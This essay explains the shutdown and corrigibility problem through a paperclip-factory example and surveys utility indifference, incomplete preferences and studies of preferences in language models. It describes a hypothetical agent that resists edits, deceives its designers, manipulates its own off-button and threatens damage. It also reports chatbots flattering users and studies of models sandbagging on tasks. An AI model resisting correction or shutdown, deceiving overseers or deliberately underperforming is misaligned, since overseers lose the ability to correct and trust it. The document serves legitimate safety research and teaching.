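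For flights and apartments, even the best-fitting utility function typically missed a model's average answers by 2 to 6 per cent of the listed prices. For hotel rooms, it missed by 19 to 45 per cent, though the comparison is rough because the hotel questions had a different structure. When Ford and colleagues compared the two kinds of question directly, they found clear disagreements in 42 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In 2 to 13 per cent, the answers clearly favoured opposite offers. In those cases, a booking program would choose a different flight or room depending on how its developer had phrased the question.

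The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the customer however much she has already spent. This is reasonable for small differences in price but less so for rent. The experiments on preference reversal show that the prices people give also conflict with their choices. Ford and colleagues did not put the same questions to people, so the models may be no less consistent than their users. But a program that relied on the models to track a customer's tastes could easily record a change in her tastes when only the wording of its questions had changed.

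### Whether the earlier or the later preferences should count

Even a machine that measured preferences perfectly would need to know which ones to act on. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman with health problems who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant were rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, it might learn to soothe her worries about her health because that worked better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up satisfied with eating fast food, which would have horrified her earlier self.

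The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a standard that doesn't depend on which preference came first. In 1971 he argued that people have desires about their own desires, and that these determine which desires are truly theirs. On this view, a craving belongs to an addict who is glad to have it in a way that it doesn't belong to one who struggles against it. An assistant that followed Frankfurt would ask the injected person whether she wants to want heroin. But it could get her approval by also changing what she wants to want, as the drugs may have done in Parkinson's patients who gamble contentedly.

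Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), looked instead at how preferences arise. In the fable of the title, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, meaning that a person's wants shrink to fit what she can get, without her intending it. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want something else. His idea explains what is wrong in the fast-food case, where the assistant lowers the woman's standards because that is easier than meeting them. It is less useful for heroin, which gives a person a powerful new desire. It may also apply too broadly. Someone who loses her sight and gradually comes to love music more than painting has adapted to what is available to her, but an assistant would have no good reason to ignore her love of music.

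Carroll and colleagues compared eight formal rules for deciding which preferences count. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he strongly objects, and the system scores −100 for showing them. Seeing them makes him a believer, and each further showing scores 100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original views. The table shows what each rule recommends if Bob starts as a sceptic.

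| Preferences that count | Does the system show Bob conspiracy theories? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| His preferences at each moment | Yes, if it runs for more than two rounds | The system benefits from making him easier to please |
| His final preferences | Yes | The system can create the person who judges it |
| His initial preferences | No | He can never change his mind |
| Those he would have had without the system | No | The system can't help him develop better preferences |
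| His preferences at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | No | The system may have to do almost nothing |
| His present preferences, ignoring the future | No | The system may use clickbait that he later regrets |
| One set that someone has chosen as correct | It depends on the choice | Somebody has to make the choice |
| Every set he could come to have | No | A single set can block an action that all the others favour |

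If doing nothing scores 0, the rule based on his preferences at each moment totals −100 after one round of conspiracy theories, 0 after two and 100 after three. Later scores therefore outweigh the initial objection if the system runs for long enough. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems which recommend videos or products come close to this rule when they are trained to maximise clicks over time. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is more like the rule based on final preferences, which may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

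Relying on a person's initial preferences can make them miserable, although it seems safer. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial preferences well would push him into writing poetry and keep him at it however unhappy he became. It would also have changed his preferences, even though the rule ignores any he acquires later.

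Under the last rule in the table, the system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Carroll and colleagues designed this rule to permit clearly beneficial changes, but it counts too many preferences, including those that only the system could produce. If an assistant could turn Bob into a fanatic who hated modern medicine, the rule would forbid it from helping the real Bob find a doctor, because the fanatic would object, even if the assistant never intended to change him.

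No rule based only on the scores can separate good changes from bad ones. Suppose Bob dislikes opera at first but loves it after one performance, with the same scores of −100 and 100. Any such rule that forbids the conspiracy theories would also forbid taking him to the opera. A reader of the heroin model had made a similar point by replacing the heroin with a sock. If a person who receives one sock then looks for another, the model has the same structure, but nobody would mind. The cases differ in ways that the scores leave out, such as whether the system deceived Bob and whether he had agreed to let it influence him.

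Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people evaluate changes in their own preferences directly, which would bring Frankfurt's idea into the formal model. Bob could then approve of learning to like opera while rejecting attempts to make him believe in conspiracies. He might judge those changes differently afterwards, so the designers would still have to decide when to ask him. Asking people both before and after a change, and telling them truthfully what the system did, would at least rule out the injection in the heroin model, because the person in that model avoids heroin when the assistant leaves her alone. It would not settle what an assistant should do for the would-be poet, who wants the change beforehand and regrets it later.

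## An artificial agent offered a new utility function

Unlike the would-be poet, an artificial agent with an explicit utility function might refuse a change that it would approve of afterwards. Suppose an agent runs a small factory, and its utility function scores one point for every paperclip. Left alone, it will make 100 paperclips. Its designers need staples, so they want to replace the function with one that scores a point for every staple. The edited agent would make 80 staples and no paperclips.

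| Future | Score by the clip function | Score by the staple function |
|---|---|---|
| No edit: 100 clips | 100 | 0 |
| Edit: 80 staples | 0 | 80 |

### Why the agent refuses

The agent has to respond before the edit, while it has only the clip function. That function scores the edit at 0 and no edit at 100, so the agent refuses. It would refuse even if the new function gave 1,000 points per staple, because it isn't using that function yet. Telling it that the designers had wanted staples all along wouldn't help either. As Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) note in *Corrigibility*, an agent can understand that its programmers meant to give it a different goal and still have an incentive to stop them from correcting it.

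The scores also show how much the agent would give up to prevent the edit. If the designers are as likely as not to make it, the agent expects 50 clips on average, so it would give up anything less than 50 clips for a lock that is certain to keep them out. It might lose less by deceiving them. If making staples a quarter of the time would convince the designers that they had already changed its goal, the agent would lose 25 clips and keep the other 75. Soares and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an agent does what its programmers intended only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction.

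In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued more generally that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification but welcome other changes. In a talk on the same subject, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he explained that a more efficient algorithm permanently improves a system's performance, while a subtle change to its goals could make it behave badly forever, judged by its current goals. He therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely before rewriting any of their own code. The factory agent would accept an upgrade that let it make 120 clips, but it would refuse an edit that made it value clips and staples equally if it would then make only 60 clips.

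A well-known thought experiment applies the argument to a person. In a version by erratio, a user of the forum LessWrong, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him but leave his other values unchanged. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want his future self to do things he now finds abhorrent. Telling him that he won't mind murder after taking the pill wouldn't persuade him.

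People do welcome some changes in what they want. A smoker may be glad to lose her craving for cigarettes, but she judges that change by her present wish to be healthy, so she follows the same rule as Gandhi.

Soares and colleagues think designers should build an agent that has no incentive to resist an edit, rather than try to deter resistance by subtracting points whenever the agent lies to them or locks a door. An agent facing those penalties would still gain from preventing the edit, so it would have a reason to search for methods that the list of penalties had missed. The researchers compare the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

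### A function that allows for the edit

Designers who expect to change their minds could plan for it when they write the original function. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes a walk on which his dog picks up something foul and drops it when he asks. He explains this by distinguishing unconditional from conditional preferences. The dog would rather eat the thing than not, but it can prefer to drop it if he asks.

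The designers could give their agent a similar function, which counts clips until they press a button and staples afterwards. Once they press it, the agent makes staples without resisting. But before that, it values the future at 100 if they don't press it and 80 if they do, so it has a reason to keep them away from the button.

The online encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference*, on Arbital, sets out three requirements for a button of this kind. The agent should want to keep the button working, should not want to stop anyone from pressing it, and should not want to cause anyone to press it. The technique it describes is meant to meet these requirements by adding points to the less valuable future until both futures score the same.

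Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person watching an AI, ready to blow it up if it turns against people. A clever AI would take control of the detonator first. But if its utility function scored its destruction as highly as its success, it would have no reason to include the detonator in its plans. Armstrong showed how to arrange this without knowing the AI's utility function. He starts with a chance event that would set off the explosives, such as a quantum measurement, and adjusts the scores of the worlds in which it happens until their average equals the average of the worlds in which it doesn't.

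Soares and colleagues adapted the method to a button. In the factory, the function becomes

U = clips, if nobody presses the button;

U = staples + f, if somebody does,

where f is the number of clips the agent expects to make if nobody presses the button, minus the number of staples it expects to make if somebody does. Here f is 100 − 80 = 20, so the edited future scores 80 + 20 = 100. The extra 20 points don't stand for clips, staples or anything else in the world. They also don't affect what the agent does after the edit, because they raise the score of everything it could then do by the same amount. The commenter on the heroin model who subtracted 1,000 from everything after an injection was using the same kind of constant.

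The compensation can't stay fixed at 20. If the agent found better machinery and could make 150 clips, the edited future would still score only 100, and the agent would sacrifice up to 50 clips to avoid the edit. If half its machines broke down and it could make only 40 clips, but as many staples as before, the edit would raise its score by 60 points. It might then misbehave on purpose to get the designers to press the button. Soares and colleagues proved that both problems arise in general, one when shutting down scores too low and the other when it scores too high. The formula avoids them by recalculating f, which would be 70 in the first case and −40 in the second.

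With this correction, the agent won't give up anything to change the odds of an edit. Suppose installing a lock means giving up one clip. The agent expects 100 points without the lock, whether or not anyone presses the button, and 99 with it, so it doesn't install the lock.

### What indifference costs

The agent also won't give up even one clip to keep the edit possible. Suppose it is building new machines and can fit them with a receiver that switches them to making staples when someone presses the button. Adding the receiver means making one fewer clip. Without it, the machines will go on making clips whatever the designers do, so the agent leaves it out.

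| Choice | Score if nobody presses | Staples if somebody presses | Compensation | Score if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the receiver | 99 | 80 | 19 | 99 |
| Leave it out | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Leaving the receiver out scores one point higher in both cases. The designers would lose all 80 staples, but the compensation fully offsets that loss. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however great the damage to the edit. Their own example is an agent that writes the software for heavy building machinery and won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button.

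This failure is hard to remove because the designers wanted the agent to behave exactly like a clip-maker until they pressed the button, and a pure clip-maker would never spend a clip on a receiver for staples. If they want it to spend something, they have to decide how much, because an agent that put protecting the button above everything else might use up the factory's resources checking it repeatedly. Soares and colleagues report that another version of Armstrong's method avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, which can lead it to take bad gambles.

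The compensation also gives the agent a reason to press its own button. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build a small mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score when the button is unpressed would be 10. The compensation is based on that figure, so the agent would also get 10 after tails, and it therefore prefers to build the arm.

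In effect, the agent plans as if nobody will press the button. If it arranges for the button to be pressed after bad news, it therefore plans as if the bad news won't happen. It could bet everything on a one-in-a-million chance and arrange for an edit if the bet fails. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing damage after a disappointment, so that the designers would press the button. It would also have a reason to remove anything that made an edit more likely after good news, possibly including the designers' own habits.

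Armstrong's original proposal offers some protection, because he recommended an event whose probability stays constant, such as a quantum measurement. A person's decision to press a button doesn't meet that condition, because the agent can influence the person. Soares and colleagues suggested that a different way of reasoning about the button might fix the problem of managing the news, but they thought the failure to keep the edit possible would be harder to fix.

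Armstrong had also warned that indifference might not last in an agent that rewrites itself. He expected such an agent to replace one indifferent function with another as long as indifference had no downside for it, but stressed that nobody could assume this.

### Present scores and future scores

Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent scores the future with the function it has now and foresees how an edit would change its behaviour. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens if either assumption fails in agents that can change their own utility functions at any moment. A "realistic" agent satisfies both assumptions. An "ignorant" agent uses its present function but expects an edit to leave its behaviour unchanged. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future with whatever function it will have by then.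 The table applies the three types to the factory, where refusing the edit scores 100 for all of them.

| Agent | Function that scores the future | Score for the edit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Present | 0 | Refuses |
| Ignorant | Present | 100, because it expects to go on making clips | Indifferent |
| Hedonistic | Future | 80 at one point a staple, 160 at two | Refuses at one point, accepts at two |

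The hedonistic agent's decision depends on how many points the designers give for a staple, even though that choice of unit doesn't affect the ranking of quantities of staples. The agent is comparing numbers from two different functions, much as the assistant in the heroin model compared a craving of 2 with a mild dislike of 1. The most attractive function for such an agent would give everything the highest possible score.

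Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that resets its own utility function, so that every situation scores 1, the maximum. A hedonistic agent submits the command and then has no reason to play well. A realistic agent would predict that it would win fewer games after the change, so it would leave its function alone. An ignorant agent wouldn't seek or avoid the change, so it could damage itself by accident.

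Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent's first plan is the best one by its original utility function, any later version of itself that it chooses to create will also act as well as possible by that function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent will not modify its utility function if it requires every modification to be a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues' result also holds for an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily.

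The theorem covers only changes that an agent makes to itself. The same calculation applies when someone else proposes the change, so Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist designers who want to correct a badly chosen function. They see a similar difficulty with agents designed to learn their utility functions gradually. If learning would change the function, a realistic agent would prefer to modify itself so that it no longer learns.

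An intelligent agent therefore won't necessarily resist editing. That depends on how it calculates, which its designers can in principle choose. But the alternatives in the table are poor. Only a false prediction keeps the ignorant agent from resisting, and anyone who could write a generous enough function could take over the hedonistic agent.

### Having no preference about the edit

Any agent that prefers one of the two futures seems to have a reason to interfere with the designers' choice. In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a similar result about shutdown, which Thorstad sets out. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that someone will press it, or make it more likely. Suppose the chances of shutdown are 50, 10 and 90 per cent respectively, and that the factory agent makes 100 clips if it keeps running and none if it doesn't. It then expects to make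 50, 90 and 10 clips. Thornley proved that, given six assumptions, an agent in this position will reliably make a press less likely. The assumptions include that its preferences are transitive and that it cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

The theorem applies only if the agent prefers one future to the other. Thornley proposes building agents that lack this preference, by dropping the requirement that their preferences be complete. His agent would have preferences only between futures in which shutdown comes at the same time. The same idea could apply to edits. The factory agent would prefer 100 clips to 99 if nobody edits it, and 80 staples to 79 if somebody does, but it would have no preference between any future with the edit and any future without it.

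Lacking a preference between the two futures is different from being indifferent between them. An indifferent agent considers them equally good, so it will prefer the unedited one as soon as that future offers one more clip. An agent that lacks a preference still lacks one when 100 clips become 101, or 150, just as someone who can't compare the pyramids with the giant panda still can't after a small pyramid is added. The designers therefore don't need to recalculate any compensation when the factory's prospects change.

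Suppose the agent can install a lock that makes an edit less likely, but doing so uses up one clip or one staple. With the lock, it will have 99 clips instead of 100 if nobody edits it, and 79 staples instead of 80 if somebody does. The lock makes things worse in both cases, so the agent has a reason not to install it, and the lower chance of an edit is no reason to install it. If the lock used up nothing, the agent would have no reason to refuse it.

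The proposal needs a further rule to keep the edit possible. Fitting the receiver gives 99 clips or 80 staples, and leaving it out gives 100 clips or no staples, so neither choice is better in both cases. If the designers had the agent ignore how likely an edit is, weight the two cases equally and value a staple as much as a clip, fitting the receiver would score an average of 89.5, against 50 for leaving it out. The proposal could therefore do better than utility indifference at keeping the edit possible, though the designers would have to choose the weights.

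Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning that they make a system perform worse. For example, an agent that won't give up a clip to affect whether it shuts down may also fail to warn a cleaner who is about to trip over its power cable. If it is also indifferent to edits, it won't give up a clip to stop a vandal from replacing its utility function with a useless one. The designers could tell it to protect itself against accidents and vandals but not against the designers themselves. They would then have to define the difference precisely enough that the agent couldn't exploit it.

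Whether the drawbacks of preventing resistance are worth accepting depends on how strongly real systems would resist. Thorstad argues that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance is incomplete. Staying in operation may help an agent achieve one of its goals, but the agent may have other goals, such as respecting what people want, that favour shutting down. Omohundro's conclusion therefore requires assumptions about everything the agent values and how much it values each thing.

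Gaps in an agent's preferences can also lead to losses. Since this agent has no preference between 100 clips without an edit and 80 staples with one, it might agree to swap the clips for the staples, then the staples for 99 clips without an edit, and end up one clip short. The stamp collector with circular preferences was worse off because she wanted to make every swap, while this agent has no reason to make any. It could also avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than an option it had already given up, but it would have to remember its past choices.

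### When an agent gains from an edit

A realistic agent will accept an edit if the result scores higher under its present function. Omohundro gave three examples in his talk. In one, which he thought unlikely, the function rewards the agent for storing a particular value where the function is kept. In another, the function takes up so much memory that the agent does better by deleting parts it never expects to use. In the third, which comes from Carl Shulman, an agent might add a desire for revenge, even though taking revenge would leave it worse off, and then reveal the change to an opponent. If the opponent believes the threat, he may decide not to attack, and the agent never has to carry it out.

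Bargaining can also give the agent a reason to accept a new utility function. Suppose a supplier who needs staples offers the factory three times as much wire, on condition that the agent uses a third of it to make staples. The supplier knows that a pure clip-maker would break the agreement once it had the wire. But if the agent lets the supplier rewrite its function so that it wants to keep the bargain, it will make 200 clips and some staples. Its present function scores that at 200, compared with 100 for refusing, so it accepts. The supplier has to be able to check that the function has changed, because the agent would make even more clips by only pretending to change.

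Designers who can credibly threaten to switch the agent off have the same kind of leverage. If the alternative is no clips, the agent will accept an edit that leaves it making 60. The threat doesn't help much with a complete replacement that leaves no clips, since the clip function assigns that outcome the same utility as being switched off.

Uncertainty gives an agent a different reason to cooperate. Suppose its function gives points for making whatever its designers really want, and it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they want clips and a 40 per cent chance that they want staples. If it refuses all changes, its best plan is to make clips, which has an expected score of 0.6 × 100 = 60. If it lets them switch it to staples whenever that is what they want, its expected score is

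0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92.

The agent now has good reason to accept new instructions from its designers. But when it switches from clips to staples, it still wants what it wanted before and has only learned what that is, so the switch is not an edit in the sense used here. Once the agent is sure what it wants, the designers' instructions are no longer useful to it.

Uncertainty also can't correct a mistake in the description of what the agent is uncertain about. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by complaining. The agent would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop the drugging by switching it off, because by its own standard the drugs are working. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean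 Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches. It treats a shutdown instruction as part of a message from a person whose preferences the machine is trying to satisfy, and argues that the machine needs incomplete preferences as well as uncertainty.

### Trained systems have no function to replace

If the designers can get past the agent's resistance, they can make a better edit than any drug or electrode can. The agent easily passes the test of fit, because it was built to maximise a utility function. The designers can make the edit as specific as they like, for instance by changing only the points for staples, though the agent will still make fewer clips if both need the same wire. The change transfers to every new kind of choice, since the agent uses the function for all of them. It also persists, perhaps too well. The staple function scores a return to clips at 0 and carrying on at 80,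 so the edited agent would resist being changed back. If the designers made a mistake in the new function, they would have to overcome that resistance to correct it.

Replacing an agent's utility function this way requires a program that contains a function someone can find and rewrite. Trained neural networks don't come with one. Training adjusts a very large number of weights until the network's behavior earns a high reward, and none of those weights is labeled "value of a paperclip". If the network has anything like a utility function, it is spread through the weights in a form that nobody wrote.

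The reward belongs to the training process and isn't necessarily the agent's utility function. Part of the confusion between the two comes from theory. Everitt and colleagues treat an agent that learns from rewards as a special case of an agent with a utility function, one whose utility at each moment equals the latest reward. This accurately describes an agent programmed to predict and maximise its future rewards, but a network shaped by rewards won't necessarily pursue them. If a trainer gives a network a reward of 1 for each clip that lands in a tray, the trained network might pursue clips, a full tray or the trainer's approval, or it might only have acquired useful habits. Each of these would have earned the same rewards during training, but they could lead to very different behaviour in a factory without trays.

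Omohundro made a related distinction about a chess robot that keeps a count of its wins. If its utility function depends on the count, the robot can stop playing and raise the number, but if the function refers to games actually won, raising the number achieves nothing. For a trained network, nobody can tell which description applies by reading the function. If the trainer changes the reward for clips to 0 after training, the network will behave exactly as before, because the reward affects it only during training.

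Omohundro expected this difference to disappear eventually. He accepted that designers might leave a system's first goals implicit in an algorithm, but he argued that a system able to improve itself would want to make them explicit so that its later versions would keep pursuing them. That may be true of a system that already has definite goals and can examine itself well enough to find them. Until systems can do this, designers who want a trained system to prefer staples have to train it further and then test what it chooses, because a language model's statements about having its values changed may not match its behavior.

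## Whether language models have utility functions

Researchers can look for a utility function in a trained network without reading its weights, by asking it to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checking whether one function fits the answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 language models, which companies train first to predict large amounts of text and then to answer users as a helpful assistant. The larger models answered as if they had a single ranking of the outcomes, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in them. In 2026 several other groups tested whether these rankings predict anything a model does besides answering such questions.

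### Choices among 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes. Some would affect the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and others would affect the world, such as a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or an asteroid strike. In each prompt, they described two outcomes, labelled A and B, and told the model to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. Its answers can vary, so they usually gave it each prompt ten times, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes.

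The 124,750 possible pairs were too many to ask about, so a program started with a random selection, then kept adding pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility and had not come up often.

The researchers fitted a random utility model much like the one for the monkeys' choices between juices. Each outcome's utility varies from answer to answer around a mean μ, with a variance σ², and

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

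If a kayak has a mean utility of 0.3, a horse has a mean utility of −0.3 and both utilities have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 73 per cent of the time. The researchers held back some of the choices and checked whether the fitted utilities predicted them. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models.

Preference cycles also became rarer. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. But many of the pairs have an obvious answer, so a model that simply reported which outcome most people would consider better would also produce few cycles.

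Gambles are a harder test of whether a model has a utility function. Mazeika and colleagues used a model's choices to estimate the utility of an even chance of $100 or nothing, as they would for any other outcome, and compared it with the average of the utilities of $100 and nothing. The two figures were closer in more capable models, including when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average utility of each individual candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

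The researchers also fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, to predict the utility of each outcome. In the larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. But a probe, like a recording from the orbitofrontal cortex, shows only a correlation. The activity might represent how good people would generally consider an outcome, and the researchers did not alter it to see whether the model's choices changed.

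In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The most capable models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than guessing among many paintings, but the fitted utilities still failed to predict well over a third of the answers.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

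The result that disturbed the most people concerned the value of human lives. According to the fitted utilities, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it may answer that it has no such preference when someone asks it directly.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated such exchange rates by fitting a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

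U(N) = a × ln(N) + b.

If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. With a d of 1.15 and an a of 0.5, the rate is about ten to one. If the model's answers were half as sensitive to the number of lives, so that a was 0.25, the same d would give a rate of about a hundred to one. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between countries or from weak sensitivity to numbers. The tenfold rate means changing the country affected GPT-4o's answers about as much as multiplying the number of lives by ten, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o would let ten people die to save one.

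The researchers also described futures in which a model's ranking of two outcomes had reversed, and estimated the utility each model assigned to them. More capable models tended to give lower utilities to larger reversals, as the paperclip agent did when it refused to make staples. But the models were only answering questions about imaginary futures, and Mazeika and colleagues say the results do not indicate that present models actively resist changes to their values.

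### Models that always answer A

For some pairs, a model gives the same letter whichever outcome is listed first. When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A in both orders, so it chose the money once and the car once. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders.

When a model answers "A" whichever order the two options are in, Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the only permitted answers are A and B. They average over the two orders, so that "always A" counts as a 50–50 choice between the options. Across a wide range of models, averaging made the fitted utilities considerably better at predicting choices they hadn't been fitted to.

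The claim that models are coherent depends partly on averaging over the two orders. GPT-4o chooses the car over $3,000 in one order and $3,000 over the car in the other. Averaging turns this contradiction into a tie, which a utility function can represent. A model that always answered A would count as indifferent among all 500 outcomes, and a function that gave them all the same utility would describe it perfectly. Coherence is therefore interesting only if the model also has definite preferences. The more capable models did choose the same outcome in both orders more often.

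Averaging over the two orders can also hide a real preference. Suppose a model's preference for coffee over tea adds 1 to the number inside Φ, enough to make it choose coffee 84 per cent of the time. A bias towards the first option adds 3 to that number when coffee comes first and subtracts 3 when it comes second. The model then chooses coffee almost always in the first case but only 2 per cent of the time in the second. The average is 51 per cent, so the model looks indifferent. A researcher would have to estimate the bias separately to recover the preference.

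Always answering A could also mean that GPT-4o has no preference between the money and the car, like the agent Thornley proposed, rather than that it considers them equally good. Testing small changes in the sum would distinguish these possibilities, but the published example has only three widely spaced amounts.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

These were all stated preferences, since the models never received what they chose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead made 20 models carry out their choices. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much more capable than GPT-4o.

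In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, with twice as many items in the longer one. Three of the tasks were tedious: converting temperatures, alphabetizing words and writing numbers as Roman numerals. Three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. A model that merely avoided long answers would choose the shorter version equally often for tedious and creative tasks whose answers were the same length. Most models chose it more often for the tedious tasks.

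Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, and it was stronger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the weaker correlation could have been due to chance.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora. The models preferred explaining concepts to recommending products or making ethical judgements, and they avoided questions to which the honest answer would be unwelcome. They almost always preferred a set of 20 artificial "leisure" questions to the rest. To create these, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then had a language model invent questions that would lead to similar answers. The models may have liked the subjects, or they may have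 responded to the phrasing, although the researchers had told the model that wrote the questions to imitate the messy style of real ones.

In the last experiment, the researchers gave the models pairs of professional tasks. The models began the task they chose from each pair, and the researchers stopped them without warning after 300 tokens, or a couple of hundred words. Scientific and technical tasks were popular, but real estate tasks were not.

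Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues estimated each model's bias towards the first or second option separately from its preferences. The table shows some of their estimates, expressed as the chance that a model would choose the first of two equally attractive options.

| Model | Choosing a question | Choosing a professional task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 99.6% |
| Mistral Large | 20% | 98% |
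| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 52% |

These biases complicate the finding that coherence rises with capability. When the models chose between questions, more capable ones had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. The correlation was still −0.60 after Wang and colleagues excluded the six models with strong position biases. When the models chose between professional tasks, however, the correlation among the 13 remaining models was only −0.25, which could easily have been due to chance.

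Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, because a model with cyclical choices is incoherent whatever causes the cycles. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict what a model will do. But a model that nearly always takes the first task may not have a contradictory ranking of the tasks, since its choices hardly depend on which tasks it is offered. Some of the improvement in coherence may therefore come from models weighing both options properly. Models that reason before answering had much smaller position biases on average.

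### Advice, refusals and the quality of work

A preference between tasks could affect which one a model picks without affecting how well it does the work. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined both effects. Slama and colleagues were concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. They reason that a model can't sandbag in pursuit of its own goals unless its preferences influence its behaviour, so they tested for that influence without telling the models to act on their preferences.

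All five models tested had highly consistent preferences, which two independent methods of asking confirmed. The preferences also predicted what advice the models gave simulated users about donations, and all five refused requests more often when the requests involved something they preferred less. The refusals are better evidence than the advice that the preferences transfer to other tasks, because recommending where to donate is another way of choosing between options, which makes it fairly close to the original questions.

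The results for the quality of work were mixed. On a set of reading questions, two models were more accurate, by less than one percentage point, when the question involved something they preferred. One was less accurate, and the other two showed no significant difference. In complex, multi-step tasks, Slama and colleagues found no evidence that preferences affected performance.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the quality of models' work more directly by offering them outcomes they preferred. They first repeated the forced-choice method with seven models. The outcomes were policies and different numbers of people or animals saved. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

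Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese, supposedly for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, one version of the prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and another offered one from the bottom third. Three other language models compared 8,400 pairs of entries and judged which piece in each pair was better, without seeing the outcomes.

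Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompts in other ways to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would detect the difference.

| One version of the prompt | Other version | Judges preferred work from the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Winning brings an outcome the model ranked high | Winning brings an outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | Does not urge it | 76.8% |
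| Calls the model a "world-class" writer or translator | Calls it a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful | Winning has no stated consequence | 40.5% |

The percentages leave out ties. The figure for preferred outcomes had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6, so it could have been due to chance, and any real effect was small on average. The effect was no larger when the outcomes were further apart in utility. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not produce better work than a competition with nothing at stake. The models could have done better, since urging them to do well improved their work.

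The models may have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction. If so, the experiment would reveal something about their beliefs without testing their preferences. But the harmful outcomes were just as fictional, and the models still did worse work in response to them. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse work may reflect that training more than a ranking of outcomes.

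They did not test the most advanced models, because of the cost, and preferences might affect effort in other situations. For example, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it. Persisting with a task is different from writing a better essay, so both results can be right.

### Reported costs and actual decisions

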